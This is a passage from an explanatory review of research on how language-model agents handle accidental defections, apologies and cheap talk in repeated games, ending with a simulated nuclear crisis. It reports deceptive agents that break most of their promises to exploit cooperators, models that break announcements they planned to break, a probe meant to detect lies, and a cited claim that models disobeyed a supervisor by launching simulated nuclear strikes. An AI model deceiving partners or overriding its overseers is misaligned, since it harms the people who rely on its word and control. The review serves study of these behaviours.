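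Some strategies do cope with errors that their designers had not expected. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) entered the programs that people had written for Axelrod's error-free tournament into a new contest with 272 strategies. The best of the old programs came fifth at an error rate of 1% and third at 5%. But these were the best of many entries, and the error rates were lower than the 10% that Claude's strategies faced.

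### Why errors helped aggressive populations

Willis and colleagues also let the strategies compete in populations of 12 players. All the players play one another, and then the software copies one of them, favoring those with high scores. The copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude.

When the population started with four players of each attitude, aggressive players took over more often with errors than without, whichever model and prompt had produced the strategies. The aggressive players' share of victories rose from 4% to 15% with Claude's default strategies, and from 19% to 28% with GPT-4o's self-criticized strategies. When eight of the 12 players were aggressive at the start, their share rose in five of six cases. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

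Willis and colleagues suggest that errors mask aggression. In a game without errors, a player who breaks a run of cooperation must have meant to. If errors are possible, the other player has less reason to retaliate, so a moderately aggressive player can be aggressive more often without being punished. Their payoff tables give this idea mixed support. With both models, under the default and realistic prompts, aggressive strategies earned more against cooperative ones when errors were possible, but under the self-criticism prompt they earned less.

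The tables also suggest a simpler cause. Errors lowered the scores of cooperative players but barely changed those of aggressive ones. Without errors, Claude's default cooperative strategies averaged 2.46 across the three kinds of opponent, and its aggressive ones averaged 1.47. With errors, the averages were 1.89 and 1.51. The cooperative players' lead shrank from 0.99 to 0.37, so luck had more influence on who took over.

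If winning were down to luck, aggressive players would win a third of the time from a balanced start and two thirds of the time when they started as eight of the 12 players. With errors, they won less often than this in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other case they won 37% of the time, which is too close to a third to mean much. So the errors mostly weakened the advantage of cooperation and did not give aggressive players an advantage.

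This also explains the one population in which aggressive players did worse with errors. Without errors, GPT-4o's default aggressive strategies scored 1.81 against each other, while cooperative strategies scored 1.55 against them, so an aggressive majority was hard to invade. With errors, the aggressive strategies scored 1.52 against each other and the cooperative ones scored 1.69 against them, and the aggressive majority took over in 59% of runs instead of 66%.

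### Newer models with the same errors

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The error rate was again 10%, but each population had 500 runs instead of 100. As with the earlier experiment, the paper does not state whether the prompts mentioned errors.

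Aggressive players took over more often with errors in all 24 comparisons, which covered four models, three prompts and two starting populations. The increase was sometimes very large. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies and an aggressive majority at the start, the takeover rate rose from 12% to 60%. That was still below the rate expected from chance alone (67% in this case), as it was in most other cases.

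The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted with realistic situations. Its aggressive strategies won 40% of runs from a balanced start and 77% from an aggressive majority, both well above chance. The errors therefore left aggressive players with an advantage. Realistic situations had made the older Claude more robust, so the same kind of prompt can affect models very differently.

It is unclear whether newer models cope better with errors. Zúñiga Bolívar found that errors reduced the share of runs that cooperative players won by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference was not statistically significant. That measure leaves out the neutral strategies, which also mostly cooperate. The newer model did worse when measured by how much errors increased aggressive victories from a balanced start, with an average rise of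 17 points compared with 12.

The paper's table of payoffs covers only games without errors, so we cannot compare the newer strategies with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.07 or with the theoretical averages. Each company's model also turned its strategies into code, whereas GPT-4o did this for both models in the original experiment. Some of the differences between companies may therefore come from the coding rather than the strategies.

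### GPT-4 and a single defection

The best-known result about unforgiving language models comes from a game in which no moves were changed by error. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and several other models that are now very old. In one test, GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others. It did much the same when the researchers changed the names of the options, their order and the story around the game.

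This looks like a failure to forgive, but it also earned GPT-4 more points than cooperating would have. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points, and defecting against a cooperator earned 10. GPT-4 scored 0 in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. If it had always cooperated, it would have scored 72. GPT-4 had also been told that the game would end after ten rounds, and in such a game a self-interested player who expects the other player to be self-interested too has no reason to cooperate.

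Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earned it 95 points, the highest possible score against this program. So GPT-4's continued defection was not due to a failure to see that the program would cooperate.

In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, an idea they took from research on forgiveness in people. GPT-4 then started cooperating again after the other player's defection. The other player was the same program as before, and its defection was still programmed rather than a mistake, so the sentence about mistakes caused the change.

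This has two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have inferred that the defection was probably an accident and that the other player deserved another chance, or it may have treated the sentence as a hint that the researchers wanted it to forgive. The researchers could have tested this by giving GPT-4 the same sentence before it played a program that always defects. If it was reasoning about mistakes, it should stop forgiving after a few rounds, since repeated accidents soon become unlikely, whereas it might continue if it was following a hint.

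### How five models reply to the last round

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method. They described the outcome of one round and asked each model for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. In the prompt, they labelled the two moves L and R, used the payoffs of the glove game and did not mention errors.

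All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four of them never cooperated after a round in which they had cooperated and the other player had defected. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, cooperated in 13 of 50 such trials. People in games without errors cooperated after 13% to 42% of first defections. Llama's rate of 26% is within that range and the other four models' rates are below it, but the models were given only one round, so they had no information about whether the defection was the first.

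The models differed more in what they did after exploiting the other player or after mutual defection. These replies affect recovery from errors, and the size of the effect can be calculated with the Markov chain method used for tit-for-tat. The last two columns of the table were calculated this way and are not experimental results. They give the long-run results if each model kept to its replies and 10% of moves flipped.

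| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting the other | Cooperates after mutual defection | Average with a copy of itself | Constant defector's average against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | 2.73 | 2.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | 100% (assumed) | 2.62 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 2.16 | 2.19 |
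| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.37 | 1.32 |

Pal and colleagues describe GPT-5's replies as falling between Claude's and those of win-stay, lose-shift. Both always cooperate after mutual defection, so the table is based on the assumption that GPT-5 does too.

Llama plays much like generous tit-for-tat, and does nearly as well against a copy of itself as that strategy does against its own copy. GPT-4o cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so one error starts a long run of mutual defection that only a rare pair of simultaneous errors can end. The cooperative strategies that GPT-4o wrote for Willis and colleagues averaged 2.62 with errors. GPT-4o can therefore produce a more robust strategy than its single replies suggest, at least when a prompt asks for a cooperative one.

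Two players who both use Claude's replies can fall into a feud after one error, even though the replies look very forgiving. Suppose Avon and Harrow both use them, and Avon defects by accident. Harrow retaliates while Avon cooperates. Avon has now been exploited, so it retaliates while Harrow cooperates, and the two are in the same feud as a pair of tit-for-tat players. Claude does better than tit-for-tat only because the next single error always ends the feud. That error makes the two moves match, and Claude cooperates after any such round. In the long run, the moves still differ in half of all rounds, even if errors are very rare.

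A longer memory can help. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, GPT-5 was willing to cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited the other player in the round before that. It accepted retaliation for its own defection, as contrite tit-for-tat does. Claude still defected whenever another player had just exploited it, whatever had happened earlier.

The last column of the table shows that quick recovery from errors can leave a model open to exploitation. With errors, a constant defector earns more against Llama, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini than each of these models earns with a copy of itself, although the margins for Llama and Gemini are too small to mean much with only 50 trials per situation. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were Nash equilibria in an infinitely long game without errors, so a model's replies can look stable in the standard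 game and still be exploitable once moves can fail.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt could also change the replies sharply. With "Maximize your own number of points" added, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected. With an instruction to think about fair outcomes, all five models became forgiving. Neither addition gave the models new information about the other player or the chance of an accident, so they forgave more or less often because their goal had changed.

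Studies can also disagree about which models are forgiving. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models saw up to 20 earlier moves and explained each decision. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving and was willing to restore cooperation even after being exploited, while Gemini 2.5 Flash punished defectors and exploited cooperators. But in the trials by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated immediately after being exploited. The two studies used different models and history lengths, and a player that retaliates at first can still make peace later.

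Payne and Alloui-Cros also say they introduced noise, but they mean adding an opponent that moves at random and, in one tournament, repeatedly returning such an opponent to the population. They don't describe flipping any moves. The language models therefore chose every defection they made, and a model that forgave one of these defections was not allowing for an accident.

### Being unforgiving and failing to consider error

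We cannot tell from a player's moves alone whether it has considered error. As the price wars between colluding firms showed, a player can retaliate even when it has considered that a defection may have been an accident. A player can also forgive without considering this. One that follows generous tit-for-tat forgives defections regardless of their cause, which Mahadew and Shock call "effectively averaging over causes".

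It helps to know whether errors occurred in an experiment and whether the players knew that they could.

| Experiment | Did moves flip? | Did the players know about errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues (people) | Yes, 6.25% or 12.5% in the versions with errors | Yes, and they learned of their own |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes, 10% | Not stated |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Yes, 10% | Not stated |
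| Akata and colleagues | No | Only in one version |
| Pal and colleagues | No | No |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | None described | None described |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Yes, 10% | Yes, but they could not see their own |

When Pal and colleagues' models retaliated, they had no reason to suspect an accident, so their replies are evidence only about forgiveness. GPT-4's behavior shows that an unforgiving model can become forgiving when the prompt mentions mistakes. The population experiments show how well model-written code copes with errors, which depends on what the models knew when they wrote it.

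Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the one with people. They told the players that unintended actions can occur, and flipped one move in ten. Even so, when the players could not exchange messages, a model without a special personality played more harshly than tit-for-tat. Its moves resembled those of strategies that punish each defection twice, or that retaliate if the other player has defected in any of the last three rounds. At an error rate of 10%, a player who always means to cooperate will defect by accident at least once in three rounds 27% of the time. By contrast, many people in the Harvard games waited for two defections before punishing.

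After mutual defection, this model returned to cooperation only 9% of the time, or 22% when the players could exchange messages. People who had retaliated returned to cooperation in 18% to 33% of cases, though that range covers slightly different situations.

This is some evidence that telling a model about errors is not enough to make it lenient, but the comparison with people is not entirely fair. The people learned when the computer had flipped one of their own moves, so they could recognize a partner's defection as a response to it. The model saw its flipped moves listed as its own choices. Some of the other players in its experiment also defected almost constantly, which makes suspicion more reasonable. The model may have considered that defections could be accidental and still judged forgiveness too risky.

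Language models may also add noise of their own. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* estimated this noise at 7% to 21% of moves. If execution errors then flip 10% of moves, 16% to 27% of executed moves differ from the simple rule that best matches the model's play. In the glove game, even strict tit-for-tat stops deterring defection at an error rate of about 22%. A partner can't easily tell which of these departures are deliberate. Strategies written as code don't add this noise, because a program applies its rule the same way every time.

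A better test would show a model the same history several times, change only the stated error rate, and ask how likely it is that the other player's last defection was an accident. If the model is initially 95% sure that the other player is friendly, the correct answer is about 16% at an error rate of 1% and 68% at 10%. A model has failed to reason about error if its answer stays the same. If it answers correctly but still retaliates, it is unforgiving, possibly for good reasons.

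## Experiments: explaining a mistake and being believed

Most of the players in those games could respond to a defection only with another move. The hospitals' agents can also write to each other. Once Avon's agent has counted 400 cases in its storeroom, it can tell Harrow's agent that the order went through twice by mistake. Harrow's agent then has to decide whether to believe it.

### Why an excuse is cheap

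Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. A friendly Avon would send it after an accident, but a hostile Avon that hoped to grab the stock again would send it too.

In the earlier example with 1,000 possible partners, 95 friendly ones defect by accident in the first week and 45 hostile ones defect on purpose, so 68% of the defections are accidents. If all 140 partners then claim an accident, Harrow learns nothing from the claims, and the probability that a given partner's defection was an accident stays at 68%. If all the friendly partners but only half of the hostile ones make the claim, the probability rises to 81% for a partner who makes it.

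Harrow can learn more from evidence that a cheat could not easily produce. The wholesaler's records might show that Avon's two orders had the same order number and arrived a second apart. An agent that had simply ordered 400 cases could not point to such a record.

An apology can also become credible if the player who makes it gives up enough points. In the glove game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3. If Avon gives Harrow 2.5 points along with its apology, both end the week with 2.5, and Avon would have earned 3 by cooperating. If it gives only 1 point, it keeps 4, so a cheat could take the stock and apologize every week. Compensation also wastes fewer points than retaliation, because it only moves them from one player to the other. Two players who always mean to cooperate and always compensate each other for accidents average 2.89 points each at an error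 rate of 10%, the most any pair can reach.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, found a similar threshold in simulated populations of 100 error-prone players. The players could agree to cooperate, with a penalty for breaking the agreement. Those who paid for their mistakes and forgave others who did the same were most successful when the payment was between the cost of cooperating and that penalty. Players who defected and apologized every time took over when the payment was smaller than the cost of cooperating, and free apologies changed little.

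Among people, apologizing can backfire. In *On the acceptance of apologies*, Fischbacher and Utikal (2013) found that when the intention behind a harm was ambiguous, people punished offenders less if they apologized than if they kept silent, but much more if the harm was clearly intentional.

### People who can state their intentions

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, studied cheap talk about errors with 312 people in Nottingham. As in the Harvard games, the computer flipped one move in eight, and players knew this rate and learned when it had flipped their own move. In half of the sessions, they also had to send "I chose A" or "I chose B" with each move, before they knew whether the computer would flip it. The message therefore stated an intention and was not a later excuse. The partner saw it together with the executed move.

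Messages increased cooperation only when it gave the partner a larger benefit. In one version of the game, a player who cooperated gave up 2 points to give the partner 4. People meant to cooperate in 44% of rounds when they could send messages and 33% when they could not. In the other version, the partner got only 3 points, and the rates were 21% with messages and 25% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Simple strategies could not sustain cooperation in that version, so players had little reason to believe a partner who claimed to be cooperating.

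Most messages were true (78% in the more rewarding game and 68% in the other). But when a player's move came out as a defection and the message claimed the player had meant to cooperate, the claim was usually false. Only 24% of these defections were accidents in the more rewarding game, and only 8% in the other. Given how often people meant to cooperate, about 10% of all defections in the more rewarding game were accidents, whatever the message, and about 4% in the other. The claim therefore more than doubled the probability that a defection was an accident, but that probability was still low.

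People also took the partner's record into account. In the more rewarding game, when a partner defected but claimed to have chosen cooperation, people responded by cooperating 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated in the round before, but only 29% of the time if the partner had openly admitted to defecting in that round. The rate fell to 16% when the partner had defected and made the same claim two rounds in a row. This makes sense, because a partner who always means to cooperate will defect by mistake twice in a row in only one of every 64 pairs of rounds.

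False claims could be profitable. Arechar and colleagues estimate that in the less rewarding game, 20% of players always defected and always claimed to have cooperated. They earned more than players with any other strategy. Only about 6% used this strategy in the more rewarding game, where honest cooperators earned about as much as these players.

In an earlier experiment, members of the same research group had the computer reveal each player's intended move. Most people then ignored the executed move and responded only to the intended one. Cooperation rose even in the less rewarding game, where messages had not helped. People can evidently separate intentions from accidents when they have reliable information, but an unverified message gives them only part of that information.

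### A small model with and without messages

Tirapongprasert and colleagues, at Columbia University, made a similar comparison with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Their prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs of the glove game, lasted 30 rounds and flipped one move in ten. Each agent had one of three personalities. The neutral agent got no special instructions. The benevolent agent's prompt said that it cared about the opponent's payoff as much as its own and did not wish to deceive. The deceptive agent's prompt said that it cared more about its own payoff and could consider deceiving the opponent, but did not order it to. Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

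In the games with messages, each agent chose its move and then wrote one sentence, which the other agent read before its next move. Messages made the neutral agents return to cooperation more often after mutual defection (22% of the time, up from 9%) and made their play resemble more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

But the agents could not have explained their accidents, because the game's history listed flipped moves as their own choices and they were not told which moves had been flipped. The prompt mentioned that unintended actions could occur, but not how often. The people in Nottingham knew about their own errors, so the two experiments differ in what an honest player could report.

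The agents don't explain an accident in the paper's example of repair either. Two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote "I'm playing Defect this round" and added that it hoped both would cooperate from then on, and in round 18 both did. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret the message as flagging a trembling hand. But the agent announced a choice and mentioned no mistake, and in describing the game, the researchers don't say whether the software flipped either agent's move in those rounds.

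The message may instead have helped the players coordinate their return to cooperation. When two tit-for-tat players are stuck in mutual defection and only one returns to cooperation, they start taking turns defecting. They recover only if both return in the same round, and a message lets them agree on when to do that, even if they disagree about who defected first or why.

Messages may also make a small model's play more consistent even when there are no errors to explain. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models play games without execution errors. Players changed their move from one round to the next 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them, and their payoffs were higher with messages. This happened even in a game where one move was always better for both players. For an older and smaller Gemma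 model, the rate fell by only 14.5 percentage points, so this effect may have been modest in the Columbia games.

The neutral agents did not score very well even with messages. They averaged 2.33 points a round with each other, according to a payoff table that appears to come from the games with messages. Two tit-for-tat players, who ignore messages, would average 2.37 over 30 rounds at the same error rate if they started by cooperating.

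The prompt may have made cooperation look less worthwhile than it was, because it gave a 70% chance of another round when every game lasted 30 rounds. With a 70% chance of continuing and one move in ten flipped, a defection against tit-for-tat gains 1.9 points now and loses only about 1.7 later. The agents did not know the error rate, so they could not have calculated this exactly, but any player who expects a short game has less reason to repair a relationship.

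### Promises from agents that may deceive

Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. Based on the published counts, at most about 3% of the deceptive agents' promises that ended in defection failed because of a real accident, so an opponent that excused these defections as accidents would almost always have been wrong.

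Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether they could use the model's internal activity to distinguish a planned lie from an honest promise that a flip had broken. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 1.00. A classifier that used only the message scored 0.65, and one that used the words of the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50.

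This does not show that the probe can detect lies. The probe used activations from the moment when the model stated its move, and that move differed between the planned lies and the accidents, so the probe may have detected only whether the model was about to write "Defect" or "Cooperate". The comparison also included just 25 accidents. The game software already recorded each chosen move, and showing this record to the opponent would have been a simpler way to verify an excuse.

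The researchers then used the average payoffs to calculate how a population would change if the more successful personalities spread, repeating the calculation 2,000 times with resampled games. Without messages, a population of neutral agents could resist the other two types in 86% of the calculations, and a population of deceptive agents could in 26%. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and benevolent agents were the stable outcome in 70% of the calculations.

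The benevolent agents won only narrowly. Against neutral agents, they earned 2.34 points a round, compared with the 2.33 that neutral agents earned from each other. But two benevolent agents playing each other averaged only 1.90, so a population that they had taken over would be worse off than a neutral one. Despite their instructions, benevolent agents meant to cooperate in only a third of rounds even with messages, perhaps because those instructions also told them to defend their score against exploitation.

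### A deceiver in a group

Messages helped deceptive agents when Tirapongprasert and colleagues switched to a four-player public goods game. In each round, every player either harvests apples or cleans up pollution. Harvesters split the available apples equally and cleaners get nothing. Pollution rises by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it steady. If too few players clean, the apples eventually run out.

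| Group | Deceiver's payoff per round, without and with messages | Each other player's payoff, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76, 7.13 | 2.14, 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92, 7.87 | 2.03, 1.21 |

With messages, the deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other three players cleaned in 62% to 63% of rounds without messages and in 71% to 78% with them, so the average number of cleaners among them rose from just under 1.9 to between 2.1 and 2.3. That was enough to control pollution without the deceiver's help, and the deceiver could harvest without cleaning.

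In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can stop cooperating with a partner that keeps breaking its promises. In the public goods game, the other agents can punish the deceiver only by letting pollution rise, which hurts them too. The prompts for this game also left out the sentence about unintended actions, so they gave the other agents no reason to think a broken promise might be an accident. The result is therefore evidence about how promises can be exploited, not about tolerance for error.

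Stronger models also break their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five. Each agent made a private plan, publicly announced a move and then chose its actual move. In groups where every agent used the same model, agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game, and had usually planned to.

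Agents sometimes broke an announcement without trying to exploit others. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal, but nearly all then ordered the cheap one, which was better for the group. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. This led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. An agent that explains its mistakes to another company's model therefore cannot assume that model will give its words the same weight.

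### Apologies after imposed defections

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies by four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the 8,640 records covers two copies of one model. The experimenters told both copies how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologize, wrote a short message and gave a reason. Each then saw the other's answers and chose one more move. In some records, the experimenters also told the copies how an earlier round had ended and who had apologized after it.

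The models differed in when they apologized. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologized after they had defected, whether or not the other side had too, and rarely apologized when they had not. Without the earlier history, Claude apologized in 17 of 30 cases after exploiting a cooperator and in 6 of 30 after the other side had exploited it. Mistral apologized in all 30 cases of each kind. When Mistral apologized after being exploited, both copies then defected in all 30 cases.

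In a second experiment with 480 of the records, an apologizing agent could also take over some of the other side's penalty points. The table covers cases where the first agent had defected and the second had cooperated. The two columns on free apologies come from the first experiment.

| Model | First agent cooperated after a free apology | Second agent cooperated after that apology | First agent paid when it could | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
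|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Claude's free apologies did give some indication of whether it would cooperate. After exploiting the other side, it cooperated in 73% of cases when it apologized and 41% when it did not. Mistral's could even indicate that it was less likely to cooperate. After mutual defection, it cooperated in 49% of cases when it apologized and 94% when it did not.

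Gemini's results fit the idea that payment makes an apology credible. Both sides cooperated after all 8 of its paid apologies but after only 4 of its 22 unpaid ones, although Gemini itself cooperated in all 30 cases. But the agents chose when to pay, so something else about those cases may explain the difference. With Claude, both sides cooperated after 9 of 16 unpaid apologies but only 3 of 14 paid ones.

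The payments were usually large enough in theory. In two of the three sets of penalties, exploiting a cooperator saved 2 points, which was less than any model's average payment. But the payment only changed the numbers that the agents saw before their last move, and no later round depended on it, so it may have been a weaker signal than a real sacrifice.

Some failures came from confusing the options rather than from insincerity. The options had the neutral names A and B, and A was defection, but Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both sides choose A as a way to cooperate. In one case, Claude apologized, gave up 2 points, recommended A to both sides and then chose it. Claude chose the option it had proposed, so this was an error of judgment, not an execution error.

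When the second agent defected after an apology, it may have been punishing the first agent once, as a contrite player would, rather than rejecting the apology. In the first experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini often cooperated after apologizing while the other copy defected. Since the records end after one move, we can't tell whether cooperation would have returned.

The agents had no accident to recognize, because the experimenters imposed the earlier outcome and told the first agent in its prompt, "You chose Option A". The study therefore tests repair after a defection that both sides had reason to consider deliberate. People in Fischbacher and Utikal's experiment punished apologies for apparently deliberate acts, so a model that responds with suspicion here might still accept an apology for a plausible accident.

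### What messages can repair

The Columbia games suggest that a message can help two willing agents end a feud, even if neither knows how it began. They only need to agree to start cooperating again in the same round. But a deceiver can make the same offer, so accepting it is safer when one more defection would do little harm and the agent can stop cooperating afterward.

A message alone is much weaker as proof that a particular defection was an accident. Avon could strengthen its explanation by sending 200 of its 400 cases to Harrow. That would undo most of the harm and give up what Avon had gained from the duplicate order, so Harrow would not need to decide whether the order was a mistake. Harrow would still have reason to watch for another duplicate order, because a cheat that has been caught might also return the goods.

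An agent can't explain an error it doesn't know about, and Avon's agent didn't know about its error when Harrow's agent accused it. Harrow's agent had seen the two orders, which Avon's agent had not, so it could have asked how many cases had arrived instead of making an accusation. That question would have led Avon's agent to check the storeroom. The party that notices an error is often not the one that made it, so agents need to ask about each other's odd moves as well as explain their own.

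None of these experiments with language models tests the whole sequence from a flipped move to a believed explanation. In a full test, researchers would tell an agent that its move had flipped and record whether it reported this. They would then give other agents a true explanation, a false one or none, and compare their next moves. Payne's simulated crisis covers the first part, since the models learned of their own accidents, and none told the rival.

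## A simulated nuclear crisis with random accidents

In a simulation by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, language models led rival states in a nuclear crisis, and software randomly made some of their actions more severe without notifying the rival. Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to testing all four abilities at once.

Researchers had tried language models in wargames before. A policy brief by the research institute Stanford HAI describes simulations with eight invented nations, all led by copies of one model. The five models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now very old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. In a separate game about a crisis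 between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

Somewhat newer models have also disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). RAND would count such a strike as an accident for the government. Payne lists random accidents among the ways his simulation goes beyond earlier work.

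### Signals, actions and the ladder

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played games in which two models each led an invented nuclear power. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, and State Beta had much larger conventional forces. The scenarios included a race for rare minerals, a test of an alliance and a report that the rival was about to strike first. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

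In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next action. It then announced an action, which Payne calls its signal, and chose the action it would actually take, which could be different. Both sides decided at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only in the next turn.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centers. Payne numbered the actions by severity from −95 to 1000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity. A side won immediately if its territorial lead reached 5 points; otherwise, whoever was ahead at the end won.

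| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Actions that roughly matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Total war by choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total war by accident | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The win figures exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but when there was one, it escalated late and mostly won. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly.

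### What each side saw of an accident

The nuclear part of the ladder begins at 125, with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Accidents could happen only when a model chose an action at or above that level. The software then moved the action up one to three rungs with a probability of 5% if the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, 10% if it was medium and 15% if it was high. This assessment appears to be the rating that each model gave when it predicted its rival's move. If so, an accident was three times as likely when a model rated the risk high as when it rated the risk low.

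After an accident, the software told the model that the escalation was unintended and prompted it to consider saying so. The model could have done this in its public statement on the following turn.

The rival saw only the more severe action. Payne's example of the history shown to the models lists each past action after the word "Chose" and labels an action that went far beyond the signal a "MAJOR ESCALATION". The worst cases were also added to a list of "significant past deceptions", which was kept for longer. The rival would therefore have seen an accident described as a choice, and a big one as a deception. The Columbia games had a similar flaw in how they described a player's own moves, but here the wording affected how a model would read its opponent.

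The paper does not state whether the models knew that accidents could happen before they had one. One scenario warned that any miscalculation could be catastrophic, but a leader can guard against miscalculation without suspecting that equipment may malfunction. After an accident, a model at least knew that its own actions could go wrong by accident, and it might have inferred that its rival's could too.

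### Checking the number of accidents

Payne counts 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. The aggressor, always State Alpha, had 34 and the defender had 12. Payne attributes the difference to the aggressor's more frequent nuclear-level actions. The two sides may also have rated the risk of miscalculation differently, which would have changed their accident rates.

The total of 46 accidents is surprisingly high. Elsewhere, Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn. The last turn of each game can add at most two more, or 42 over 21 games, so there were between 268 and 310 nuclear-level actions in all. The accident rate was therefore 15% to 17%, although the rules allow at most 15%.

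Chance could explain a small excess, but only if the models had rated the risk as high almost every time. At a rate of 10%, we would expect 27 to 31 accidents, and the chance of getting 46 or more would be below 1%. Models in a nuclear standoff may well have rated the risk as high. But the appendix also describes twelve comeback victories as 35% of the total, which would be right for 34 games, not 21. The counts of accidents and actions may therefore come from different sets of games.

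Accidents occurred in about one in every six or seven of the models' nuclear-level actions. This is close to the one-in-eight rate in the Harvard experiments with people, but the people in those experiments knew the rate.

### Leaving room for an accident

In two games, accidents turned GPT-5.2's chosen action into total war. In a game about a feared first strike, the model had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), one rung below total war. In the other, about the survival of its regime, it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes (725), three rungs below total war.

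We can calculate the risk of each choice. The top rungs of the ladder are 575, 725, 850, 950 and 1000. Any accident from 950 leads to total war, assuming that larger accidents stop at the top rung, while only a three-rung accident does so from 725. The paper does not give the probabilities of the three accident sizes, so we assume in the table that they were equally likely.

| Chosen action | Rungs below total war | Accidents that reach total war | Risk at accident rates of 5%, 10% and 15% |
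|---|---|---|---|
| 575: nuclear attack on a homeland base | 4 | None | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 725: several tactical nuclear strikes | 3 | Three rungs | 1.7%, 3.3%, 5% |
| 850: threat against major cities | 2 | Two or three rungs | 3.3%, 6.7%, 10% |
| 950: final nuclear warning | 1 | Any | 5%, 10%, 15% |

GPT-5.2 was therefore unlucky when it chose 725, which had at most a 5% chance of ending in total war. Its choice of 950 was riskier. To rule out accidental total war, a player that knew the rules would have had to stay at 575 or below.

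The value of such caution depends on how bad total war is. Suppose that choosing 950 instead of 575 raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and that the accident rate is 15%. The higher rung is then the better choice only if total war is less than 2.7 times as bad as losing rather than winning (0.40 / 0.15). For a real country, total nuclear war would be far worse than that.

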